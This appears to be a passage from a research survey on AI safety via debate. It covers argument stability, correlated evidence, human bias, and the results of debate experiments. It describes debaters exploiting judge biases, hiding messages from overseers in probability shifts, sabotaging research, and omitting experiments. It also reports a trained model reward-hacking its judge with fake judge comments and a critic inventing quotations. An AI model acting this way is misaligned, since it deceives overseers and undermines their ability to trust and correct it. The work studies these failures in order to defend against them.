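The last way to avoid the bound is to ask less of debate. The theorems so far concern correct answers, but UK AISI suggests that guaranteeing only honesty might need less stability. It tentatively defines Alice as honest if no small circuit with access to models like her can distinguish her wrong answers from her right ones much better than chance. Alice's claim that RSA-2048 is prime would fail this test, because a quick calculation shows that it is false. A wrong guess about which interval contains RSA-2048's smaller factor could pass, since nobody with her abilities could tell that it was wrong.

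Such a guarantee would be useful because, according to UK AISI, most real computations contain at least one unstable step. A debater may have to spell out what a vague question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there can invalidate everything that follows. The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows these steps. UK AISI considers this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental mistakes at such steps to do less damage than deliberate ones, and has asked researchers to prove that preventing only the deliberate ones requires less stability.

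## Which questions have stable arguments

No one knows how often real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that their work offers one route to stability but leaves this question open. Theory can show which kinds of argument are stable. Stability depends mainly on whether a claim needs every step of a chain to hold or draws on many pieces of evidence.

### Chains of steps and bodies of evidence

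A proof of 1,000 steps is an AND of 1,000 claims, so it fails if any one of them is false. In empirical science, many findings often support one claim, which can survive even if several of them turn out to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect rho to be a small constant where people reach the truth by combining uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments.

The field is only a rough guide, because the same field can contain both kinds of argument.

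| Claim and argument | What would overturn it | rho |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem holds, by a proof of 1,000 steps | Any one step | 1,000 |
| A drug works, because 66 of 99 studies support it | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
| A program works, because it passes 30 tests and any bug would make at least three fail | Any three tests | 10 |
| A company made no illegal payment, because none of 300 pages of records shows one | Any one page | 300 |
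| The company made an illegal payment, because one page shows it | That page | 1 |

The last two rows adapt an example from Guan and colleagues, in which a model has to determine from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. A debater who accuses the company has a stable argument, while one who defends it has a fragile argument from the same records. Chen and colleagues introduce their protocols with a similar example, in which a person has to verify that every passage of a long legal contract is correct. This is an AND, so it fails their robustness condition unless the task has added redundancy.

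Redundancy in the test suite can lower rho. If each of the 30 tests were the only one that could reveal some bug, the aggregator would have to require all 30 to pass, and rho would be 30. When every bug makes at least three tests fail, the aggregator can tolerate two mistaken reports of failure and still distinguish a working program from a broken one, which reduces rho to 10.

Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence but relies on fuzzy judgement at every step. If each of 50 necessary steps has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, all 50 hold only 36% of the time, so a protocol that rejects the argument loses little. It loses more when the debaters have good reason to be almost certain of every step but the judge can't share their certainty.

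### Sending the mathematics to Lean

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an "optimistic hope" that all relevant problems fall into two classes: those that depend very precisely on individual subclaims, such as mathematical proofs, and those that don't, such as scientific knowledge from noisy data. A future protocol could then require debaters to prove every mathematical subclaim in Lean, where a computer checks each step, and to debate only the rest.

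The earlier claim, which needs a correct theorem and at least two sound studies out of three, has a rho of 2.5 at its top split. If the theorem's proof has 1,000 steps, debating it raises the sensitivity along that branch to 2,500. With a Lean proof, the only question left for a person on that branch is whether the formal statement means what the argument needs it to mean, so the sensitivity falls back to 2.5. But the claim still depends entirely on that one answer, because a computer can confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement.

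The proposal doesn't help with long chains of informal reasoning, such as the honest physics arguments in Barnes and Christiano's experiments. Those arguments relied on intuitions about pressure and buoyancy that are hard to formalise, and they didn't consist of many separate findings that a vote could combine.

### The 2025 route: votes over independent evidence

The first version of the prover-estimator paper offered a general way to make fragile arguments stable by replacing each human question with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. The idea comes from John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable components by running copies of each part and taking the majority result.

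The construction needs a supply of evidence, which the paper called being s-supported. A class of yes-or-no questions (a "language" in complexity theory) is s-supported if s pieces of evidence are available for every human question at the bottom of the argument. In the form that the proof uses, each piece must give the correct answer with probability above

1 − ε/(4n)

whatever the other pieces show. Here n is the length of the original question and ε is the size of the errors that the argument has to withstand.

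The construction then works as follows:

1. Write the argument as a tree of AND and OR gates with w inputs each.
2. Replace each input with a majority vote over κ copies of the part of the tree that produces it.
3. Give every copy its own evidence, so that no two votes share a piece.
4. Let one split of the debate cover one gate together with the votes that feed it. The width q is then w × κ.

Each level of voting multiplies the evidence needed by κ, so each original question needs s = κ^d pieces of evidence. For arguments that take n^c steps to check, Theorem 8.3 of the 2025 version shows that if s is on the order of c^d, the new tree gives the same answer as the old one with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), and is stable with a rho of 1/2. The width is at most on the order of c × (8/ε)^c.

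Suppose an AND has 99 true subclaims and ε is 1%. The proof allows each vote a 1.5% chance of error, which covers both Bob's mistakes and flaws in the evidence. If errors are independent, the AND would wrongly come out false 78% of the time with one vote per subclaim. With five votes per subclaim, a majority is wrong about 0.003% of the time, so the AND is wrong at most 0.33% of the time. This is below half of ε, as a rho of 1/2 requires.

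The required evidence is hard to find. Over three levels, five votes per subclaim require 125 independent pieces of evidence for each question at the bottom. The proof's formula is more conservative and gives 11 votes, which require 1,331 pieces. It is hard to imagine what even 125 pieces would be when the question is whether a table agrees with the text beside it.

### Why the theorem did not survive the correction

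The proof used the old definition of stability, which made Bob's errors nearly independent, as majority voting requires. Under the corrected definition, an opponent can coordinate the errors, and the votes then make the AND less stable. If each of the 99 subclaims has five votes, there are 495 votes in total, each wrong with probability at most ε. Three wrong votes on one subclaim are enough to overturn the AND, so an opponent who concentrates the errors this way can overturn it with probability 495ε/3. This makes rho 165, compared with 99 without the votes. The July 2026 revision omits the whole section on supported languages.

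An argument is stable under the new definition if it has a wide margin, as in a vote of 66 to 33. This partly answers one of the two open problems in Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions than independent evidence. The other problem was when people can find independent evidence in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could even tell if the pieces were independent.

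The 2025 construction relied on independence for safety as well as usefulness. Ordinarily, a fragile argument threatens only completeness, because a true claim may lose. But in this construction, the votes replaced the original human questions and so determined which answer counted as correct. If most of the evidence for some question was wrong, a perfectly played debate would reward the wrong answer, and the protocol couldn't detect this. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* quotes the 2025 paper's statement that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles".

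### When the evidence shares a blind spot

The note's main case is a shared blind spot that makes all s pieces of evidence wrong together 1% of the time, however large s is. Weaker correlation also limits what extra votes can achieve. Let p be the probability that one vote is wrong and c the correlation between the errors of any two votes. The share of wrong votes then has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (s − 1)c) / s

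With N independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

N = s / (1 + (s − 1)c)

If c is 1, N is 1 for every s, which is the case of the shared blind spot. If c is 0, N equals s. For a correlation of 0.01, the formula gives the following:

| Votes collected | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |

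As s grows, N rises toward a limit of 1/c, or 100. The note gives this limit correctly, but 100 pieces of evidence count as only about 50 votes, not the 100 that its wording suggests.

Even the figure of 100 effective votes is too reassuring. It describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, and says little about how often that share passes one half. For the second question, the note uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount. With a very large number of votes, the probability of a wrong majority is at most

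σ² / (σ² + (1/2 − p)²), where σ² = c × p(1 − p)

If p and c are both 1%, this is about 0.04%, or one vote in 2,400. A majority of 100 independent votes would be wrong less than once in 10^70.

For any given correlation, the worst case has a normal state and a rare bad state in which slightly more than half of the votes are wrong. The note is not quite right to call the shared blind spot the worst case, because making every vote wrong uses more errors than a wrong majority needs. With p and c at 1%, such a total failure can happen only about once in 9,900 votes. If the opponent can also choose the correlation, the majority can be wrong up to 2% of the time, twice as often as in the note's main case. This matches the corrected definition, under which a large unanimous vote has a rho of about 2.

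The note proposes one defence, which is to estimate the correlation from a prover's past debates and distrust any vote for which Cantelli's bound is too high. An auditor would need about 30,000 votes with known correct outcomes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure that happens once in 9,900 votes. The note adds that a patient prover could build a clean record before exploiting the blind spot. The blind spot may also affect many parts of the tree, particularly if one model, or several similar ones, produced all the evidence.

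### Wrong answers and misleading evidence

The corrected definition protects against correlated errors in the answers to subclaims, but not against evidence that is misleading even when every answer is right.

Suppose 66 of the 99 papers on the modelling assumption support it, but all 66 used the same faulty dataset. The effect depends on how Alice words her subclaims:

- **"This paper is correct and supports the assumption."** The subclaim is false for all 66 papers, and correct answers lead to the correct verdict. Bob or the human may overlook the fault in every paper at once, but this is a correlated error in the answers, and rho limits how much damage such errors can do.
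- **"This paper reports a result that supports the assumption."** The subclaim is true for all 66 papers. Everyone answers correctly, the majority favours the assumption, and the verdict may still be wrong.

With the second wording, the aggregator fails its only requirement, which is to return the correct answer when every subclaim is answered correctly. You can't detect this failure from any value of rho, because rho measures the effect of wrong answers to subclaims, and here there are none.

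Alice could add a subclaim that the papers don't share a serious fault. Everything would depend on that subclaim, so rho would rise by 1, from 3.9 to 4.9. An FBS debate with a limit of 4 would reject the split. If the limit were raised to 5 at all three levels, a 99% chance of catching a lie would take 574 runs instead of 293. The debaters would also need evidence that the papers are independent, and the pieces of that evidence could share a fault too. The note mentions debating independence this way and warns of the same regress.

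Chen and colleagues' suggestions for adding redundancy face a similar difficulty. One is to rephrase a question and take the majority answer. This helps if a person misread the first version, but not if they have a mistaken belief about the subject, which would affect their answer to every version.

### Stability against compactness

Barnes and Irving debated the old definition in the 2025 discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, and Barnes's objection about proofs applies only to that definition. Her broader point, that stability trades off against compactness, still holds. A fragile argument can be easy to check if it is short. A single AND of ten steps has a rho^d of 10, slightly less than the roughly 11 for six levels of unanimous three-way votes. Adding evidence to stabilise an argument therefore helps only if the tree doesn't grow too much.

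Irving replied that an argument also needs A-provability, because without it, artificial redundancy could make any problem stable. His example was the multilinear extension of a problem, a polynomial that agrees with the original function when every input is 0 or 1.

For example, the AND of two bits has the extension xy. To support a claim about the value at x = 1, y = 1, Alice picks a line through that point, such as x = 1 + 2t and y = 1 + 3t. Along this line, xy equals 1 + 5t + 6t², so its values at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 35 and 70. She lists the values for t = 1 to 20, and the aggregator accepts the list only if one quadratic fits all of them and gives her answer at t = 0. If her list passes this check but her answer is false, her quadratic is wrong and can agree with the right one at no more than two points, so at least 18 of her 20 values are wrong. A majority vote on whether the values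 are correct has a rho of 2, even though the original AND may be part of a very fragile argument.

For two bits, Alice can easily calculate the twenty values. For a function of 100 bits, the value at a new point is in general a weighted sum over all 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30 terms. Alice may know the answer to every question she could meet in practice and still be unable to compute this sum. A-provability rules out such decompositions because an honest Alice couldn't answer their subclaims. A-provability is just as necessary under the corrected definition, because the artificial vote is stable under that definition too.

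### What a model knows but cannot argue for

Debate would be widely useful if the debaters could find a compact, stable, honest argument for nearly everything they know. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, though perhaps rare, and mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model can learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences, by matching patterns of use across large amounts of text in each language. Someone who speaks only one of the languages can't check the translation, and the model may have no short explanation of why a word means what it does.

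An artificial example shows why such knowledge may lack a stable argument. Suppose a million passages each give a weak clue about a word's meaning, and 51% of the clues favour the correct translation. If the clues are independent, the evidence is overwhelming, because 51% is 20 standard deviations from an even split. But an opponent could reverse the majority by changing just over 1% of the clues, so rho is about 51. A small majority among a vast number of clues can therefore justify near certainty but still fail in a debate because it is unstable.

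Jacob Pfau agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority, and proposed a dataset to test this. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge would not, and they would argue about whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was correct but unusual, so checking its steps would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

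Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could accept some unstable arguments. It would need a way to test whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. They probably would in a short mathematical proof, but not in the search for a factor of RSA-2048.

Suppose an argument is an AND tree with three branches at each of ten levels. If Bob recognises the flawed branch 99% of the time at every level, he reaches a hidden flaw in about 90% of debates. If he picks at random, he reaches it in one debate out of 59,049. The judge could therefore trust the argument after a few failed attacks, but only with good evidence that Bob can recognise flawed branches in that particular argument. Bob tries to get such evidence for one narrow kind of question when he tests Alice with a product of two primes that he chose himself.

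Barnes did not expect her protocol to solve the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check. The protocol would help when the version of an argument that people can follow is long and fragile, provided the debaters have a faster way to find its flaws. But a model may also know things that it can't support with any argument people could understand.

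## What happens when the human answers or the debaters fall short of the model

The theorems about debate assume that the human answer at every leaf is correct, and those about prover-estimator debate also assume that both debaters have the same knowledge. If either assumption fails, debate can reward wrong answers even when every argument is stable.

### Perturbations of the ideal computation

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving divided the safety of debate into two questions:

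1. Are all small perturbations of the ideal computation safe?
2. Does debate training produce one of them?

A perturbation is a version of the ideal computation in which some answers or probabilities are slightly different. Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so the trained debaters will at best reproduce a perturbed version. Developers can't choose which one, so every perturbed version has to be safe.

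The protocol theorems mainly address the second question by showing when Alice does best by giving the answer that the tree of human judgements would return. Stability matters in these proofs because it limits how easily Bob can lie about a true claim, or gives him a fair chance of finding a false subclaim. The proofs don't depend on whether the human judgements are good, so if the people at the leaves all believed in astrology, the debaters would learn to give astrological answers.

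Stability only partly helps with the first question. If every vote in the running example splits 66–33, mistakes on any 4,912 of the 970,299 leaf questions can't change the verdict. But rho doesn't show how many mistakes people make, or whether a debater can steer the argument towards them.

Occasional random errors are the easier case, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to average out over training. They still matter for FBS debate, where the judge rejects Alice's answer after a single loss. If people misjudge 1% of leaves at random, an honest Alice has about a 5% chance of winning all 293 runs in the running example. The judge would instead have to compare her loss rate with the rate expected from human error, which takes about 1,500 runs for 99% confidence in either direction.

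### A prover who writes for the judge's biases

Systematic errors in the human's answers don't average out. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the same post, asked what happens if people always find positively worded claims probable and negatively worded ones improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she can word them to suit her answer. Bob could predict the biased answers instead of the true ones, but people's answers may not be consistent with each other. Steiner argued that Alice could then catch Bob either disagreeing with the human or contradicting himself.

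A debate with one split shows how this works. Alice defends a false claim with a majority vote on three false subclaims, worded so that people accept all three. The reward ratio is 2/3, so an honest Alice would earn 4/9 against an honest Bob. Suppose Bob correctly gives the main claim a probability of 0, and Alice bets that this is too low. He now has two options:

- He can predict the human answers and give all three subclaims a probability of 1. This contradicts his 0 for the main claim, and Alice earns 2/3.
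- He can stay consistent by giving each subclaim a probability of 1/3. The human then accepts the subclaim that Alice picks, and she again earns 2/3.

Bob does better to give the false claim a probability of 1 from the start, which limits Alice to 4/9. Either way, she earns at least as much as she would by being honest. The completeness theorem's guarantee applies to whichever answer the human judgements support, which here is a false one. In FBS debate, Bob picks the branch at random, so Alice can't choose it, but she still chooses the wording.

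Irving replied that systematic bias can break the first of his two conditions before the second matters. He was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for it and "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. A debate over such a scheme could end at a question that the judge would like to answer yes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that debate can succeed only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Researchers have rarely studied systematic bias in scalable oversight.

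In the safety case of Buhl and colleagues, a model that imitates human judges decides the training debates, so errors can come from the imitation as well as from the judges' own mistakes. In the worst case, the model misrepresents the judges on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, though good judgement there may not carry over to other fields. To trust the imitation, they would rely on evidence that the model isn't capable enough to scheme.

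### Letting Bob overrule some human answers

One response is to make the computation itself withstand a limited number of bad answers. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from a computation that would be safe if people made no systematic errors. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. His protocol adds a rule to an ordinary debate in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it:

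1. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks every possible question as accepted or rejected.
2. The classifier may reject at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. The debate goes ahead. Whenever it uses the human answer to a rejected question, Bob may replace that answer with any other.

If Alice's statement is false, Bob can reject exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers, so the computation runs as if people made no mistakes. But if her statement is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to replace correct answers with wrong ones. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win only if her argument holds no matter which share ε of the answers Bob changes.

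Suppose ε is 0.1% and μ gives equal weight to every leaf question in the running example. Bob may then rewrite 970 answers. If every vote splits 66–33, reversing the result takes 4,913 changes, so a true claim survives Bob's rewrites even if people get another 970 answers wrong. If the argument is an AND of all the leaves, Bob can defeat a true claim by rewriting one answer. The requirement that a true claim survive such changes closely resembles the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues.

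A classifier that covers every possible question is too large to write down, so Irving proposes using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, taken just after Bob has seen the original question. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question, and he returns to his saved state each time, so his answers can't change to suit the debate. The judge tests him on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too often. But Cliff has to work out in advance what to reject anywhere in the tree, which could be very hard. Irving would like to build him gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because the same question may come up in different branches.

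### Which questions, and how many errors

The protection depends heavily on μ. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. People may be right about 99.9% of ordinary questions, but Alice may learn to ask only the kind they get wrong.

If the rule uses the natural distribution, Bob can reject all of those strange questions, because together they make up a tiny share of it. But the questions in an honest debate on a specialised topic may also make up a tiny share, so Bob could reject those too. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai illustrated this by replacing the human with an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually halt. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers. Bob can change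 every one of them, so Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without the oracle.

Using the induced distribution avoids this, because Bob can then rewrite only a small share of the answers that the debates use. But people may be wrong about much more than a share ε of the questions that a debater wrote to mislead them. Developers can observe the induced distribution in the trained debaters' behaviour, whereas they may not know the natural one. With either distribution, the limit on human error remains an assumption.

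Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answer to compare with the human one. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and that comparing these with the ordinary answers gives some idea of ε if μ is known. This comparison would miss any bias that the experts share with the ordinary judges. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the most human error the system can guard against while still making progress, which may be less than people actually make.

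Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate leaves out the causes of mistakes. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. A protocol that modelled these causes might protect against likely errors without having to withstand every possible set of errors of the same size.

### When Alice knows more than Bob

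The soundness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets Bob's circuit call Alice, so he can use any heuristic she has. Without this access, the payoffs can reward Alice for repeating Bob's mistakes.

Suppose many questions look the same to Bob, and he knows only that the answer to 90% of them is yes. He gives each a 90% probability. Alice recognises the exceptions, and for each one she can split the claim into a majority vote on three subclaims that she knows are false. With a reward ratio of 2/3, she earns the following on a question whose true answer is no:

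| | Alice says yes | Alice says no |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward, for matching a draw from Bob's 90% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Reward for betting that 90% is too high | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Alice earns most by giving the false answer and then betting against it, and the rules don't penalise the contradiction. Training would teach her to repeat Bob's best guess, so her answers would never reflect her extra knowledge. If Bob had the same heuristics, he could recognise the exceptions too and would give them a low probability.

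Irving's remedy is to let Bob see Alice's reasoning or context. If her advantage comes from documents she has read, showing them to Bob removes it. If it comes from her training, he needs similar training or a record of her reasoning that includes whatever she relied on. Even so, Irving expected a much stronger Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

FBS debate is less exposed to this problem because Li and colleagues designed Bob's picks to depend only on the structure of the argument. But a better-informed Alice may predict better where people go wrong, and Bob's picking rule does nothing to counter that.

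### Correct answers chosen for another purpose

Even with perfect judges and equal debaters, a model can often choose among several correct answers. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, give the example of a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model systematically omits things the researchers have overlooked. It could also write correct code that makes a later attack easier. They call this the exploitable search problem.

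Their proposed solution is a game that makes the model choose at random among good outputs:

1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output. She wins if Bob's classifier doesn't label it evil.
3. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Suppose ten research plans are equally good. If Alice proposes one of them half the time, Bob can label that plan evil and win half the time. If she picks evenly among the ten, he can win only a tenth of the time by labelling one plan. With unlimited computing power, she therefore spreads her choices evenly over all the high-scoring outputs, so a hidden preference can't influence which of them she picks.

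Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful output has a harmless one near it with a similar score. Choosing evenly between the two then makes at least half of Alice's outputs harmless. A critic in the discussion replied that half is far from enough, and that Bob could also label the harmless outputs evil, which would push a well-behaved Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that harmful outputs should be rare among all the high-scoring ones, and that random choices make it hard to pursue the same hidden aim across many questions. Neither point has been proved for models with limited computing power.

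A debater can also use its arguments to influence what the judge believes about questions outside the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the cause, which nobody debated.

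One analysis uses the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate, where Alice reports a probability at every step and the judge must tolerate small discrepancies. Alice wants to reveal one hidden bit, so she shifts every probability slightly up or down depending on the bit's value. For a computation with a Lipschitz constant K of 1, she can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400 while changing her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point.

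The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until a substantial share of the hidden information has been revealed. This result assumes that every step's true probability is between 1% and 99%. Ignoring constants, revealing that share takes about six million steps, fewer than the 20 million that such a debate needs before it saves any human answers. Stability makes the problem worse, because the tolerated shift is inversely proportional to K, so Alice can adjust the probabilities more freely when the computation depends less on their exact values.

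Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Random errors mostly cancel in this average, but a constant shift does not. With this check, Alice has at most a 1/150 chance of winning if she adds a constant shift of 1/(d√W) or more, where d is 150K rounded up. If she is unbiased, she still wins at least 60% of the time. W must be at least 256 to catch shifts that would otherwise be safe for her, and the judge has to check all W steps. The guarantee covers only constant shifts. If Alice changed the direction of her shifts in a pattern that her intended reader knew, they would cancel in the average but still carry the message.

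### Stability in the debate safety case

The safety case of Buhl and colleagues combines these conditions in one argument. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The case has four main claims:

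| Claim | Main conditions | Dependence on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | Training can find good strategies, and the models don't avoid high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Indirect: rho^d affects how many debates training needs |
| At such an equilibrium, only a small share of answers are wrong | The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, human input is good, and the ideal computation is stable | Direct |
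| The error rate stays low during deployment | Debate training continues on the agent's real work | Only through the second claim |
| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Serious harm takes many bad actions | Only through the error rate from the second claim |

Irving's first question is whether slightly perturbed versions of the ideal computation give true answers, and Buhl and colleagues list stability among the reasons to believe they do. The protocol theorems use stability to answer his second question. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support the stability part of their case and left its evidence box blank. They suggest that developers might convert an unstable computation into a stable one, but would then have to show that the two give nearly the same answers.

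Like Brown-Cohen and Irving, they think stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Safety again requires that developers not rely on Alice's answers in fields where her reward is low.

The fourth claim depends on counting errors. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them may be bad, the developers should expect about ten bad actions. They need evidence that sabotage would take many more than ten, and that the agent can't coordinate its actions across resets. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, since the agent might save its errors for cases that the human judges can't catch. But this count leaves out sound advice that omits an important experiment, because that advice would count as correct in a debate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that harmless-looking choices could add up to serious harm, and point to work on unexploitable search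 as a possible remedy.

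## What debates with people and language models have tested

Buhl and colleagues left a blank space for evidence of stability, and no experiment has yet filled it. To reveal obfuscation, an experiment needs debaters who split claims recursively, so that they can hide a flaw among the subclaims. Some honest arguments must be long, because a judge can check a short one completely. The debaters also need a strong incentive to win, since a model that merely follows an instruction to argue may never discover obfuscation. The human debates of 2019 came close to having all three features, but most later experiments lack at least two.

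Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate could help judges who hadn't seen a text the debaters had read, but helped less when everyone saw the same information, according to a summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges' accuracy rose by four percentage points after the debaters were trained.

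### Models that argue without training

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The stronger model wrote programs for 976 competitive programming problems and solved 120 abstract grid puzzles. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with each answer. After two rounds of speeches, the weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

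The results below are changes in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
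| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The two small changes are within the range of chance. In the other three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

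The claim that a program is correct is a very large AND, because the program has to work on every input. A critic can refute the claim with one input that breaks the program, but in an obfuscated argument the critic can't find that input. The experiment therefore shows debate working when the critic knows of such an input, and stability would make that knowledge unnecessary. The two pairs without a gain don't show obfuscation either, because the critic was about as unsure as the judge whether an answer was wrong, whereas Bob is certain that RSA-2048 isn't prime.

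In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models cooperate instead of compete. Two models start with different answers to an expert-level question, one right and one wrong. At each turn they look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and either model may adopt the other's answer. On three benchmarks, a weaker judge chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2%, or about chance, after standard debates in which neither model could concede.

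Looking for the source of a disagreement is like following one path down a decomposition tree. But the design assumes that both models reason in good faith, and its theory assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer they agree on, so the judge would usually accept a falsehood if both models agreed on it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat both their method and debate. Obfuscation is a way to win dishonestly, so the experiment could not have revealed it.

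### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

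Judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy was highest when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

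The main percentages correspond to 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is significant, but with so few judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debaters didn't split their claims, and each debate had at most 600 words, so neither side could build the kind of long argument in which flaws are hard to find.

Recursion might also help people resist persuasion, because it directs them to one inconsistency. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), only two of the eight judges who based their verdict on inconsistencies in a story sided with the biased debater, compared with 119 of the 188 other judges. Eight people are too few to settle this, and they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

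### Models trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters to win. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who argued that her solutions were wrong. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training.

When trained alone against the same judge, Alice learned to trick it, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge itself. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When she debated Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and she kept her accuracy. Her best score with Bob was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% alone and 77.3% when the reward came directly from the correct answers.

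This is good evidence that an opponent can improve what a model learns, but these debates had no tree. Bob wrote one critique of the whole solution, and in some runs Alice replied. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate because his long critiques impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50–150 words. They note that this stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, so an honest critic could not have made a long argument. When they weakened the judge further, Bob often invented quotations. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored much of the lost accuracy.

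In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues based Bob's reward on the correct answers, and he learned to tell whether Alice's solutions were right. When the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Obfuscation could also produce this gap, because Bob could recognize that a solution was wrong without being able to show where. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to record whether Bob can locate the faulty step.

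### The one trained version of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou's failed experiment is the only published attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 took the human's place at the leaf, where a majority vote over several checks decided the verdict.

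Guan and Hou tracked three main quantities over up to 100 rounds of training with the smallest model:

- Bob's Brier score, the squared difference between his probability for a subclaim and the verdict on it;
- Alice's average reward;
- how far training had moved Alice from the model she started as.

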